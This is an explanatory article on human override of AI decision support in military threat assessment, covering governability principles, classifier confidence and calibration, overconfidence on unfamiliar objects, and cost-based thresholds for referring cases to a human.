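# Human override of AI decision support in military threat assessment

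## Threat assessment, decision support and the meaning of governability

Threat assessment is the military task of judging whether a detected object is hostile, how dangerous it is and how urgently it needs a response. The object may be a ship, an aircraft, a vehicle or a group of people on foot. Armed forces now give parts of this task to decision support systems, which are software that analyses information and recommends actions while a person formally makes the decision. An override is any human act that stops, reverses, postpones or replaces what such a system has decided or recommended. Defence ministries and manufacturers discuss the power to override as part of "governability", a system's property of letting people enforce their control over it.

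Such software is already in use. The Pentagon's Maven project, which dates from 2017, automatically detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI of all kinds, not only threat assessment, as of February 2026.

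### From sensor to act

Seven steps lead from a sensor image to the use of force: detect, track, classify, estimate intent, recommend, decide, and act. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, gives an example in a fictional scenario where an officer guards a military camp with AI assistance.

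An airborne camera covers several square kilometres around the camp. At that distance people and vehicles are specks, so the software detects them by their motion rather than their appearance. It tracks them by joining successive detections into a trajectory. It can classify them only coarsely, mainly by size, for example as a fast vehicle to the south or a group of people approaching from the east.

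Estimating intent is harder. The software checks each trajectory against restricted zones and the usual pattern of movement in the area, then scores possible behaviours. For the group on foot near the fence, "playing" and "running" score about equal, while "digging" scores lower but is still quite possible. Digging near a military camp could mean a buried explosive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that this step deserves more suspicion than the others because predictions about human interactions, unlike those based on physical laws, lack accurate models and directly observed data. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the impact point of a ballistic missile as an example of a prediction that can rest on physics.

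The officer points two steerable cameras at the scene. The close-ups show children playing to the east and, to the south, armed people on a truck that has since turned towards the camp. The software then uses a rule engine to recommend measures. An engineer wrote the rules before the mission to match findings to measures, following standing procedures and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when and how it may use force). The software recommends having the local police escort the children away and taking a stronger measure against the truck. The officer decides what to do, and the camp's forces carry out the decision.

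A rule engine of this kind cannot check the label it receives. If children are labelled "armed fighters", the engine will apply the rule for armed fighters to them. Early errors are so dangerous because every later step can work as designed and still carry the error forward, and by the time it reaches the officer it looks like a reasoned recommendation.

Even in this cautious design, the software takes one action without being asked, putting the guards on standby before the officer has decided anything. This is easy to undo and probably sensible. Still, the statement that "the human decides" may be true of only some steps in the chain.

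### What happens if the operator does nothing

Unlike an autonomous weapon, a decision support system does not carry out the action itself. Probasco and colleagues use the term "decision support" only for cases in which a human uses AI to make a decision, and exclude physical control, such as steering a missile in its final approach. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...".

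The department counts a weapon as autonomous if it needs no further input to fire, even if an operator can step in and stop it. It calls an autonomous weapon with this kind of override "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Academic writers usually speak of a loop instead. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, the system proceeds and no person can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised one.

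If the operator is distracted, overloaded or unsure and does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop stays idle, which may mean a missed attack, while a weapon with a human on the loop fires. Overriding the system therefore means withholding approval in the first case and interrupting the weapon before it fires in the second.

The same hardware can be used with a human in the loop, who must approve each engagement, or with a human on the loop, who supervises and can intervene. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", and the drone can carry out an entire mission autonomously. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator must still make the final decision to engage. Operating procedure had put the human back in the loop, and a later change of procedure could reverse that without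 any visible change to the drone.

In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways dispute the presumption that decision support is safer because a person always decides. They argue that the software structures the decision before the human enters it, and they point out that the Pentagon's directive does not cover such software. In their illustration, analysts ask a system for targets and receive a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and a commander and a military lawyer weigh the risks. People make every choice, but they choose among options that the software has put together, and an analyst can reject a listed target far more easily than notice a missing one.

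The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that cue targets to operators and prioritise selected targets, but it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The same ranking software therefore appears to fall under the directive when it is part of a weapon, but not when it runs on a headquarters computer.

### Four versions of governability

The term "governable" came into US policy from the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body that recommended principles for military AI in October 2019. In the Board's draft, a governable system could detect and avoid unintended harm and allowed for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if it showed unintended escalatory or other behaviour. The U.S. Department of Defense adopted a shorter text in February 2020. Its *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* requires "the ability to disengage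 or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It omits the words "human or automated" and so leaves open who or what does the deactivating.

NATO followed in 2021 with six principles, and its wording on governability is close to the American wording. It adds "appropriate human-machine interaction" and gives disengagement and deactivation as examples of steps people might take, which allows for milder ones. The alliance's revised strategy lists the same six principles.

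In *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence*, Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues (2021) argued that the Board's draft was too vague about which forms of control are desirable, how people should exert them, and how little control is still ethically acceptable. They also thought the Board had missed an opportunity to address human autonomy, which would protect people's ability to contest and override AI decisions they consider mistaken.

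Taddeo and colleagues' first principle, "justified and overridable uses", mostly concerns the decision to resort to AI, which must be overridable if it becomes clear that using AI leads to unwanted consequences. Control over a running system comes under another of their principles, meaningful human control, which requires at least a human on the loop who understands the system and can "unplug" it in time. They limited their principles to support functions and non-kinetic operations such as cyber defence. They left the use of physical force, in which they include AI that helps to identify targets, for later work.

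HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB draw on the US principles and Taddeo's, and apply them to that postponed field. In their version, a user must be able to "override an AI-based decision at any point or completely deactivate" the system.

| Text | What people can undo | Under what condition |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Defense, 2020 | The running system | It shows unintended behaviour |
| NATO, 2021 | The running system, by deactivation or other steps | It shows unintended behaviour |
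| Taddeo and colleagues, 2021 | The choice to use AI, and the running system | Unwanted consequences or mistakes come to light |
| HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, 2025 | A single decision, or the whole system | None: at any point |

Being able to switch a system off is different from being able to overrule one of its outputs. The US and NATO texts provide for deactivation when a system misbehaves, so somebody must first conclude that it has gone wrong. A misclassification may give no such sign. A classifier that labels a whaling ship as a warship because the scores slightly favour that label is working as designed, but it is wrong about this ship. An operator who sees the mistake needs to reject that label and keep the rest of the picture, especially if a real attacker may be near. If the only way to correct the error is to switch the system off, the operator loses every other warning and so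 has good reason to hesitate.

By contrast, the power to overrule single decisions is inadequate when the system keeps making the same error. If a software update makes it label every fishing boat as a patrol boat, an operator who corrects the labels one at a time will eventually miss one, so turning the system off is the better response. A force needs both powers, but the US and NATO texts mention only one.

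The US requirement to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" assigns that ability to the AI capability itself and gives no person power over a particular decision. A generous reader could infer such a power, since an attack on a fishing boat is certainly an unintended consequence, but the text doesn't state it.

It is uncertain how far these principles, which are not binding rules, govern daily practice. GAO describes "Responsible AI" as the Pentagon's way of implementing its 2020 principles, alongside a January 2026 strategy that puts speed first. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials say the department's AI projects do not always follow its guidelines closely.

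### The white paper's five principles

The demand for an override "at any point" thus comes from the white paper. Three of the paper's seven authors work for HENSOLDT, a German manufacturer of military sensors, and four for Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute. A firm with a commercial interest in AI decision support systems therefore helped to write the principles for judging them. That does not make the principles wrong, but it is a reason to ask what evidence supports the paper's conclusion that AI assistance can be "well-aligned with ethical principles".

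The evidence consists of three designed scenarios: a submarine on surveillance, the camp, and a reconnaissance vehicle overlooking a city on the edge of a demilitarised zone. Each comes with mock-up screens and a description of existing techniques that could produce them. There are no trials with users. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB wrote every scenario so that the officer notices the warning, reads the explanation correctly and decides well.

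They set out five principles: traceability, proportionality, governability, responsibility and reliability. Traceability means that the user can understand a result and how the system reached it, and that the system logs its outputs and the user's actions for later review. Proportionality requires results to comply with humanitarian law and the rules of engagement and to serve a legitimate military objective. It also requires weighing the threat against the risks of the countermeasure. The human who decides is ultimately responsible, though engineers share responsibility for what they build. A reliable system performs robustly within its defined uses and alerts the user when its confidence is low or its result is ambiguous.

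Governability depends on traceability in this scheme. An operator who sees only the words "military vessel" and a recommended countermeasure has no grounds for accepting or rejecting the recommendation. To overrule the system for a good reason, the operator has to know what the label is based on and what would follow from accepting it. The US traceability principle is less demanding. It requires that "relevant personnel" understand the technology and its development, with auditable methods and documentation. This helps engineers before deployment and investigators afterwards, but it does little for an officer who has seconds to decide.

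HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB go on to argue that responsibility lies with the user because the user can understand the result and act on that understanding. This is the weakest point of their argument. They concede that methods for explaining AI results work only to a certain level, and that making a system of many layers transparent is highly challenging. When the explanation fails, the operator is still responsible but lacks the understanding needed to exercise that responsibility.

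The white paper is also inconsistent about the human's role. It places the human in the loop, as the "final and sole decision-maker", yet it describes a danger that the system could select "military vessel" because of a slightly higher score and countermeasures could then begin if the user were unable to override it. If a human were truly in the loop, no countermeasure could begin without their approval. The danger arises in a system with a human on the loop, or in one where approval has become a formality.

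The three scenarios also contain no override of bad advice. The software requests help, recommends gathering more information, or gives advice that turns out to be sound. No officer has to notice that a confident recommendation is wrong, reject it and call off the response in time. The scenarios therefore do not show when the power to override would prevent a fatal misreading.

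## How a small lead in confidence becomes a recommendation

The warning about a slightly higher score comes from the white paper's first scenario, in which a submarine on surveillance encounters a whaling ship. Enemy warships are unlikely in the area but possible. Cameras on a mast scan the whole horizon, and software searches the panorama for vessels and checks them against rules for threats such as attacks and collisions.

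### The whaling ship

One neural network, the detector, draws a box around each man-made object and crops the picture to that box. A second network, the classifier, then gives every type of vessel on its list a confidence score, which people often read as the probability that the type is right. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB suggest training the detector on public collections of ship images. For the classifier they chose the 20 best-represented classes in the Jane's Fighting Ship Database, a reference catalogue of naval vessels.

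In the scenario, the detector finds three vessels, matching an earlier sonar scan. The software labels two of them civilian but cannot classify the third. To show that this could happen, HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB present results for a stock photograph of a whaling ship. "Training ship", which they call a "rather civilian" class, scored 28%, and "patrol boat", a military class, scored 20%.

The officer's screen puts a red box around the third vessel and warns that the software needs help. It also shows that, for the same range, course and speed, the software would apply a collision rule if the vessel were a fishing boat and predict an attack if it were a warship. A heatmap overlay marks the parts of the picture that raised each score, which helps the officer zoom in on the bow and recognise a whaling harpoon. The submarine dives to avoid a collision.

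The paper's warning about countermeasures that nobody can override applies to a case where the military score is slightly ahead. In the published example the civilian class leads, so a system that took the highest score would have reached the harmless conclusion, but only by luck. The vessel was a whaling ship, neither a training ship nor a patrol boat, and the heatmaps traced the two scores to its rigging and harpoon. Navies also own training ships, which is why a naval catalogue lists them. The safe outcome therefore depended on somebody's judgement that the training ship class is "rather civilian".

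### From raw scores to one label

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, which can be any positive or negative number. Most classifiers then convert the raw scores into confidence scores with the softmax function. For a list of K classes with raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the confidence in class k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Taking exponentials makes every score positive, and dividing by their sum makes the scores add up to 1. The class with the highest score then usually becomes the label.

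A small change in one class's score can change that label, as this invented example with three classes shows. In the second pair of columns, the raw score for "patrol boat" is 0.2 higher, perhaps because a wave hid some of the rigging.

| Class | Raw score | Confidence | Raw score after the wave | Confidence after the wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ship | 2.0 | 47% | 2.0 | 43% |
| Patrol boat | 1.9 | 43% | 2.1 | 47% |
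| Tanker | 0.5 | 10% | 0.5 | 10% |

The two leading confidence scores have each moved by about four points. But if the threat rules receive only the label, the software now predicts an attack where it had applied a collision rule, with no intermediate outcome to reflect how close the scores were. Over several seconds of footage of a rolling ship, the recommendation could switch back and forth.

Under softmax, the difference between two raw scores equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their confidences. For the published confidences of 28% for the whaling ship and 20% for "patrol boat", that difference is ln(28/20), or about 0.34. If the raw score for "patrol boat" rose by 0.34 and the others stayed the same, both classes would have a confidence of about 26%. Any further rise would make the system classify the whaling ship as a warship. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB do not report how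 much the scores varied between pictures, so it is unclear how far the example was from that point.

### What the highest-score rule discards

The margin is the difference between the two highest confidence scores, which was eight points for the whaling ship. Unless the classifier passes the scores along with the label, the next piece of software can't distinguish a label that wins by 51% to 49% from one that wins by 98% to 1%. The white paper's design passes them along, so the officer gets a warning.

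A small margin between classes doesn't always matter. If "frigate" scores 46% and "corvette" 44%, the margin is only two points, but the classifier has assigned 90% to the two types of warship combined. If both types call for the same response, a warning would distract the officer unnecessarily. The margin between groups of classes that call for different responses is more useful, and how small it has to be to trigger a warning depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

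The rule also ignores every class below the top one. In the whaling example, "training ship" and "patrol boat" together account for 48% of the total, which leaves 52% spread over 18 classes. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB do not report those scores or how they divide between civilian and military types. The military total could be anything from 20% to 72%. Here is one invented way to fill in the gap:

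| Class | Side | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training ship | Civilian | 28% |
| All other civilian classes together | Civilian | 10% |
| Patrol boat | Military | 20% |
| Corvette | Military | 16% |
| Frigate | Military | 14% |
| Minesweeper | Military | 12% |

With these numbers, the highest-score rule returns a civilian label even though the military classes add up to 62%. The result depends on how finely the designers divided the list. If they had merged the four military classes into one "warship" class whose score was the sum of the four, the same picture would have produced a military label. A catalogue of fighting ships presumably has many warship classes, which would tend to split the military share.

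Adding up the scores on each side is a poor remedy when the object is not on the list. Suppose that 16 of the 20 classes are military and that nothing in the picture favors any class, so the classifier gives each one 5%. The military total is then 80% whatever the ship is, because 80% of the listed classes are military.

Softmax handles objects outside the list poorly because its scores must add up to 1 even if no class fits. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, describe softmax confidence as a relative score. It measures which known class explains the picture best, but not whether any of them explains it well. A classifier trained on 20 classes cannot output "something else" unless its designers add that option.

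HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB accept that the whaling ship "seems to be unknown" to their system. This doesn't surprise them, because such ships are rare and found in only a few parts of the world. They expect unseen types to turn up at any time, especially in military settings.

Rare ships are a problem even for systems that include them among the types they can assign. In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, a 2026 paper on finding vessels in satellite images, the system assigned the wrong type to one in seven of the vessels it detected. Four classes made up 80% of the vessels, while the 33 rarest classes made up less than 1% each. The researchers averaged their main classification measure over only the ten most frequent classes because performance on the rare ones was hard to measure. A good average score for ship recognition may therefore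 be a poor guide to how well a system recognizes whaling ships.

### When a score can be read as a probability

An officer who sees "28%" on a screen will probably take it as a probability. Softmax alone doesn't justify this, because it turns any set of raw scores, however poor, into positive numbers that add up to 1. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) makes the point, for a very different kind of classifier, that scores can be treated as probabilities only if the calibration error is low.

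Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p,

$$P(\text{the label is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

If the white paper's classifier were calibrated, about 72 of every 100 vessels it labelled with 28% confidence would have the wrong label. By the classifier's own figures, the label "training ship" was probably wrong.

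The usual way to measure calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers sort a large number of predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of correct labels, and then they average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{|B_i|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_i|$ is the number of predictions in bin i, N is the total, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Take a test on 1,000 vessels with three bins:

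| Vessels in the bin | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 90% | 85% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 70% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 40% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.07, so stated confidence is off by seven percentage points on average. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, suggests that users who want to avoid large errors may also need the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. It is 0.10 here.

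Expected calibration error (ECE) and maximum calibration error can both be low even when a classifier mislabels every member of a small group of unusual objects. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 vessels, including 20 whaling ships, with 90% confidence each. It labels 882 of the 980 ordinary vessels correctly, or 90%, but gets all 20 whaling ships wrong. Its overall accuracy is 88.2%, so its ECE is 0.018. The maximum calibration error is also 0.018, because all the vessels are in the same confidence bin. Most engineers would be pleased with that result.

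A classifier can be well calibrated without being useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model is calibrated if it gives the base rate for every input. In waters where 95% of ships are civilian, software that answers "civilian, 95%" every time is perfectly calibrated but will never identify a warship.

Engineers can often improve calibration after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores by the same number T before applying softmax. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) notes that this leaves the label unchanged because it preserves the order of the scores. Temperature scaling therefore cannot correct the label when a model classifies a whaling ship as a patrol boat.

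Rescaling the raw scores does change the margin, however. In the three-class example before the wave, "training ship" led by about four points. Dividing the raw scores by 0.1 gives 20, 19 and 5, and "training ship" then leads by 73% to 27%. The picture and the ranking are the same, but a rule that warned the officer about any margin under ten points would no longer do so. A margin therefore means little until the scores are calibrated, and a threshold that worked for one version of a classifier may fail after an update.

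### How well calibrated are classifiers of overhead images?

On clean pictures that resemble the training data, a classifier's confidence often matches its accuracy quite well. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for a small classifier to use. On two sets of ordinary colour images taken from above, the average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was about 0.02.

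Under heavy simulated cloud, the ECE rose to 0.44 for models pretrained on satellite and aerial images, but only to 0.25 for models pretrained on everyday photographs. Neither temperature scaling nor combining several models could reverse the increase. A third method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The task was to classify whole scenes, so these numbers don't carry over directly to a ship seen through a periscope, but naval sensors are exposed to similar changes, such as fog and spray.

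Roschewitz and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested 420 trained models on medical, wildlife and everyday images. Methods that improved calibration on changed data often made it worse on familiar data. They also found that classifiers built on foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad collections of data) were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch.

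Changes to the software can affect a model's calibration as much as changes in the weather. *Prompting without Panic* (2025) includes tests of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written labels. One version had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.1% on aircraft photographs and 7.4% on satellite images. After test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the wording of the labels to each new picture, its ECE rose to 16.8% and 21.5%.

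A detector's measured calibration also depends on what testers count as a correct detection. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied infrared images from drones, in which a person fills less than a thousandth of the picture on average. They measured calibration errors of about 0.065 to 0.069 with the usual test, which requires the predicted box and the true box to overlap by at least half. For a person 4 pixels wide and 12 high, a box that is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically overlaps by only 30% and fails. Of the boxes that failed this test and had no other person to confuse the match, 84% passed an alternative test based on distance. A buyer who compares two detectors by their calibration error needs to know which test each manufacturer used.

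Buyers of systems built on pretrained satellite-image models may have no calibration figures to compare. Lehmann and colleagues searched 152 papers that introduce such models and found no calibration measurements.

### Why a classifier can be sure about something it has never met

Training teaches a classifier to separate the classes on its list, so it raises the score for "patrol boat" when a picture has features that distinguish patrol boats from the other 19 classes, such as what looks like a gun on the bow. Ordinary training doesn't penalize confidence about objects that never appear in the data. A hypothetical whaling ship with a larger harpoon and no rigging might therefore score higher as a patrol boat than many real patrol boats do. The mathematics behind this example is fairly general.

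Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if you keep multiplying almost any input by larger numbers, a very common kind of neural network will approach 100% confidence in its answer. The network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input. The growing input eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and never leaves it. From then on, the gap between the leading raw score and the others grows in proportion to the distance the input moves, and softmax turns that growing gap into rising confidence.

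These networks become more certain as the input gets further from the training data, which is the opposite of what a user would want. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because a large enough gap between scores stays large after division by any fixed number. Rejecting low-confidence cases doesn't help either, because the network's confidence is high. Hein and colleagues also showed that an older design, the radial basis function network, avoids this problem by giving nearly equal scores to all classes far from its training data.

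Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no photograph can be arbitrarily far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. The theorem explains a tendency, but only experiments can show how strong that tendency is for real ships and aircraft.

Chen and colleagues ran such an experiment with photographs of aircraft. They trained a classifier on 50 types and then tested it on 50 others. The classifier accepted its own label if its confidence was above a threshold and otherwise rejected the picture as unknown. The threshold was strict enough to reject 47.5% of the pictures of familiar types, but the classifier still accepted 31% of the unfamiliar aircraft as familiar types. It accepted 87% of the unfamiliar aircraft for which its confidence was at least 90%.

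Better image recognition did not solve the problem. With an older, weaker encoder, the share accepted in that high-confidence group was 48%. With the stronger encoder, the software correctly labelled and accepted 50% of familiar aircraft, up from 10%, but it also became more confident about aircraft it had never seen.

Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy that checks whether the picture resembles the training examples of the class the software has chosen. With this check, the share of unfamiliar aircraft accepted fell to 7%, but the software also rejected 70% of familiar aircraft. A plain confidence threshold with the same rejection rate would have accepted 33% of the unfamiliar aircraft, so the method helps, but few operators would tolerate a system that returns seven out of ten familiar aircraft as unknown.

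For ships the evidence is more mixed. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, used radar images of cargo ships, fishing vessels and tankers. They trained classifiers on two of the types and tested whether low confidence identified ships of the third. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar ship gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50% is no better than chance. They compared softmax confidence with the distance between an image's features and the average features of the nearest known class. The table gives the best result among six pretrained models in each case.

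| Type missing from training | Fine-detail radar, softmax | Fine-detail radar, distance | Coarse radar, softmax | Coarse radar, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo ship | 63% | 60% | 46% | 58% |
| Fishing vessel | 42% | 66% | 75% | 83% |
| Tanker | 43% | 88% | 58% | 48% |

In three of the six cases softmax did worse than a coin toss, because the classifiers tended to be more confident about the unfamiliar ships than about the familiar ones. The fishing vessels are the closest match to the white paper's whaling ship. For them, low confidence was a fair sign of an unfamiliar ship on the coarse images, but on the detailed images the classifier tended to be more confident about them than about familiar ships. Distance was usually the better signal, but it failed for tankers on the coarse images and was much worse at catching ordinary mix-ups between known types. A navy could not have guessed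 this pattern in advance, so it would have to test its own classifier on its own sensor with some ship types deliberately left out of the training data.

A model can also misidentify ship types it was trained on when the sensor changes. When Awais and colleagues trained one of the models on the coarse images and tested it on the detailed ones, it labelled almost every cargo ship correctly but mislabelled every tanker and fishing vessel. Its overall accuracy was still 64%, because most of the ships were cargo ships.

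The background can have a similar effect. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, took a standard set of radar images of ten military vehicle types and blacked out the vehicles. A network trained on the thin frame of ground that remained still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time. On a newer set with 40 civilian types, a network was 97% accurate in the places where it had trained but 23% accurate in new ones. Hiding the surroundings in the new places raised accuracy to 31%, so the background had been misleading the network.

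Shaya also tested types that had no training images from the test angle. When no type had images from that angle, accuracy was 22%. When most types had them, accuracy on the few without them fell to 9%, and the network assigned most of their pictures to the types it had seen from that angle. Adding pictures of enemy vehicles from a new angle to a military image library could therefore make a network more likely to mistake a civilian vehicle for one of them, unless someone also adds matching pictures of civilian vehicles. This is an inference, because Shaya tested only civilian types.

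HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB treat low scores for several classes as a sign that an object is unknown, and credit their engineers with enabling the system to "detect and report its own uncertainty". This worked for the whaling ship, where the margin was small and the warning was justified. Such a warning is clearly worth including. But they support the claim with only one photograph, which they chose for the purpose. The tests on aircraft and ships suggest that other unknown vessels would get a high score and a wide margin, so no red box would appear.

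Lehmann and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from their cloud tests. At the highest severity, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models remained overconfident. Letting them decline to answer when their confidence was low could not filter out wrong answers given with high confidence. A system that refers only low-confidence cases to an officer would let those errors through.

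## Error costs, thresholds and handing the case to a human

Even a perfectly calibrated probability that a vessel is hostile is not enough to decide whether to attack it, because the decision also depends on how bad it would be to attack a harmless vessel or spare a hostile one. For example, suppose software attacks any vessel that is more likely to be hostile than harmless. If 100 vessels each have a 52% chance of being hostile, it would attack all of them, and on average 48 would be harmless.

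*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule that the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting as though the less probable class were true. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud of that size would cost it much more than annoying a customer.

### The cost of each mistake

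Let p be the probability that the object is hostile, $C_a$ the cost of attacking a civilian and $C_m$ the cost of missing a real threat. Correct decisions cost nothing in this simple version. An attack is a mistake only if the object is civilian, so its expected cost is $(1-p)C_a$. Holding fire is a mistake only if the object is hostile, so its expected cost is $pC_m$. Attacking is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_a < p\,C_m, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_a}{C_a + C_m}$$

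Suppose attacking a civilian vessel carries a loss of 9 and missing a threat a loss of 1. If the probability that a vessel is a threat is 0.52, attacking has an expected loss of 0.48 × 9 = 4.32 and holding fire has one of 0.52. Attacking has the lower expected loss only when the probability is above 9/(9+1) = 0.9, and 0.52 is far below that.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, since doubling both leaves the threshold where it was.

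| Cost of attacking a civilian | Cost of missing a threat | Attack only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 |

With two classes, the highest-score rule corresponds to the first row. Elkan notes that standard training methods, which aim for accuracy, implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. So even if a system's designers never discussed costs, it has a built-in cost ratio that counts a dead fishing crew and a missed patrol boat as equally bad. Setting the threshold from costs can also be dangerous, as the last row shows. If someone decides that a missed suicide boat is four times as bad as a sunk civilian one, the calculated threshold would mean firing at boats that are probably harmless.

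*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), an article on the ethics of targeting, argues that "more likely than not", or a preponderance of the evidence, is the right threshold for combatants, partly because it strikes an appropriate balance between the values at stake without adding up the number of people on each side. In the formula, this threshold makes the two costs equal. Equal costs are hard to accept in the whaling ship case, where the submarine could dive. A force that can easily protect itself in another way loses little by holding fire, so $C_m$ is small and the threshold should be high.

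Costs are also easy to count twice. Elkan says all costs must be measured from the same baseline, and cites a published loan dataset whose cost table breaks this rule. A navy could make the same mistake by crediting an attack with the value of a sunk enemy ship and then counting that value again as an opportunity lost by holding fire. In the illustration, this would raise the apparent $C_m$ from 1 to 2 and lower the threshold from 0.90 to 0.82.

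### When asking a human is cheapest

The system may also decline to decide and refer the case to a person. The classic treatment is Chow's rule, from *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Let a referral cost r, which covers the officer's time and attention, and assume for the moment that the officer always finds the right answer. Referral is cheaper than holding fire if $r < pC_m$, and cheaper than attacking if $r < (1-p)C_a$. The system should therefore ask when

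$$\frac{r}{C_m} < p < 1 - \frac{r}{C_a}$$

With r = 0.3 and the earlier costs, the range runs from 0.30 to about 0.97. The vessel at 52% is well inside it, with an expected cost of 0.3 for asking, 0.52 for holding fire and 4.32 for attacking. The upper limit is above the old threshold of 0.9 because a wrong attack has such a high cost that a check is worthwhile even when the system is fairly sure.

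*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the rule depends only on which side of each limit p lies. If the upper limit is 0.8, values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Calibration errors therefore affect the decision only when they move a score across a limit.

Officers make mistakes too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds the reviewer's own errors to the cost of review and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every kind of case. Suppose the officer wrongly attacks 5% of the civilian vessels referred and misses 10% of the hostile ones. The expected cost of a referral becomes

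$$0.3 + (1-p)(0.05)(9) + p\,(0.10)(1) = 0.75 - 0.35p$$

and the range shrinks to between 0.56 and 0.95. For the vessel at 52%, the cheapest choice is now to hold fire without asking.

Delay narrows the range further when a real threat is approaching. With a perfect officer, a referral costs $0.3 + p\,d\,C_m$, where $d$ is the probability that a real attacker strikes before the officer answers.

| Chance that a real threat strikes first | Ask a human if p is between |
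|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 and 0.97 |
| 25% | 0.40 and 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.60 and 0.92 |
| 67% or more | never |

When d reaches two-thirds, the range of p in which asking a human is the best choice shrinks to the original threshold of 0.9, which again separates attacking from holding fire. Time pressure does not justify shooting in a doubtful case. At p = 0.52 and d = 50%, asking costs 0.56 and holding fire 0.52, so losing the chance to consult a human changes the best choice from asking to holding fire.

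The model so far treats holding fire as final, but operators can usually take another sensor reading. Suppose a real threat has only a one-in-five chance of striking before the next reading, and that reading will show for certain whether the threat is real. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.2p, so the threshold for attacking now rises to 9/9.2, or about 0.98. The threshold falls towards 0.9 as the vessel approaches and time for further readings runs out.

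### Why most alarms can be false

These rules require the probability that this object is hostile in these waters, which is different from the share of hostile ships that a detector recognises. If 100 of 10,000 vessels are hostile, a detector that flags 90% of the hostile vessels and 5% of the harmless ones raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Only about 15% of its alarms are right, although most people would call it a good detector.

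Raising the probability that a vessel is hostile from the initial 1% to the threshold of 0.9 requires evidence that is 891 times as likely to come from a hostile vessel as from a harmless one. An alarm from this detector is only 18 times as likely. Three independent alarms would be enough, but alarms from three cameras looking at the same harpoon are not independent.

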